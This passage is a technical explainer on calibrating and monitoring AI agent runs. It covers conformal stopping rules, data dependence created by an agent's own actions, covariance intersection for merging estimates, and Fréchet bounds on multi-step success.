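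In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use whole runs to decide when to stop an agent. Their monitor learns simple warning signs, such as a repeated action followed by a tool error. It adds up the evidence step by step and intervenes once the total passes a threshold. The method assumes that runs that need intervention are exchangeable with each other, and that runs that don't are too. With Ministral 3 8B on software-repair tasks, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct results among the agent's outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that it should have left alone.

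Whole runs can stop being comparable too. Suppose the water agent starts asking the user a question whenever its set contains several meanings. The replies change what the agent does next, so its new runs differ from the runs used to set the threshold. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this circular dependence in planning and control, and accounts for it by limiting how much the scores can change after each update.

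*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two other ways to handle data that an agent's actions have changed. A developer can give more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, or adjust the method after each outcome. The second approach works even if the data change in unknown ways, but as *CAS* (2026) explains, it guarantees the chosen rate only over a long period. An agent could miss ten answers in a row and make up for it later, but that wouldn't help a person who needed one of those ten.

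In principle, the first approach can handle any dependence. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that suitable weights exist for essentially any joint distribution. Calculating them requires knowing that distribution and considering every ordering of the cases, and 20 cases have more than two quintillion orderings. Prinster and colleagues derive practical versions for particular situations, such as a program that chooses its next experiment by a known rule. For a language-model agent, the general method would require knowing the dependence, which nobody does.

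Ignoring the assumption can have severe consequences. When Li applied a classifier calibrated on one network's traffic to another's, its prediction sets never contained the right label, even where the classifier's first choice was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, which would at least have alerted an operator.

### Covariance intersection

Engineers face a similar problem when they merge measurements in sensor networks. A tracking station may receive an estimate from a neighbour with no record that it contains the station's own earlier data, and would then count those data twice. Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann developed in the 1990s, merges such estimates without requiring their correlation.

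For two estimates of one quantity with standard errors a and b, the standard error c of the merged estimate is:

1/c² = ω/a² + (1 − ω)/b²

The user chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, to make the result as precise as possible. If the two errors were independent, both inputs would have a weight of 1. Using the weights ω and 1 − ω, which add up to 1, ensures that the rule never overstates the precision of the result, whatever the correlation, provided that neither input's precision was overstated.

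Suppose two agents estimate a city's water use at 212 and 218 litres per person, each with a standard error of 10. If their errors are independent, the average of 215 has a standard error of 7.1. Covariance intersection with equal weights also gives 215, but keeps the standard error at 10. If the second agent's standard error were 20, the best choice would be to use the first estimate alone.

The rule is more useful when each estimate is precise about a different quantity. Suppose one agent estimates household use with a standard error of 2 litres and industrial use with a standard error of 20, while the other agent's standard errors are 20 and 2. With equal weights, the merged estimate has a standard error of 2.8 litres for both quantities, which is only slightly worse than 2 and much better than 20.

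One can apply the same idea to probabilities by averaging their log-odds, but the result has no guarantee. Imagine two agents that each endorse ten claims, of which eight are true. If they have only two claims in common, both could be false or both could be true, so the chance that a claim is true when both agents endorse it could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If they have nine claims in common, at least seven of those (78%) must be true. Even a cautious answer requires some knowledge of how often the agents agree.

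### A range or a single number

The simple formulas for a run produce one number each, and nothing in that number indicates how much it depends on an assumption:

| Method | Twenty steps at 0.98 | Twenty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum or average | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Fréchet bounds | 0.60 to 0.98 | 0 to 0.95 |

A wide range can still be enough to choose an action. Suppose again that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, and that an answer is correct only if all twenty steps succeed. If the probability of success is the product, 0.67, publishing has an expected value of almost zero. If only the bounds are known, the expected value could be anywhere from −2 to 9.4 points. A check that uses 1 point and stops every wrong answer would raise the expected value by 7 points at the lower bound and reduce it by only 0.6 at the upper one. A developer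 who doesn't know how the steps depend on each other has a good reason to run the check.
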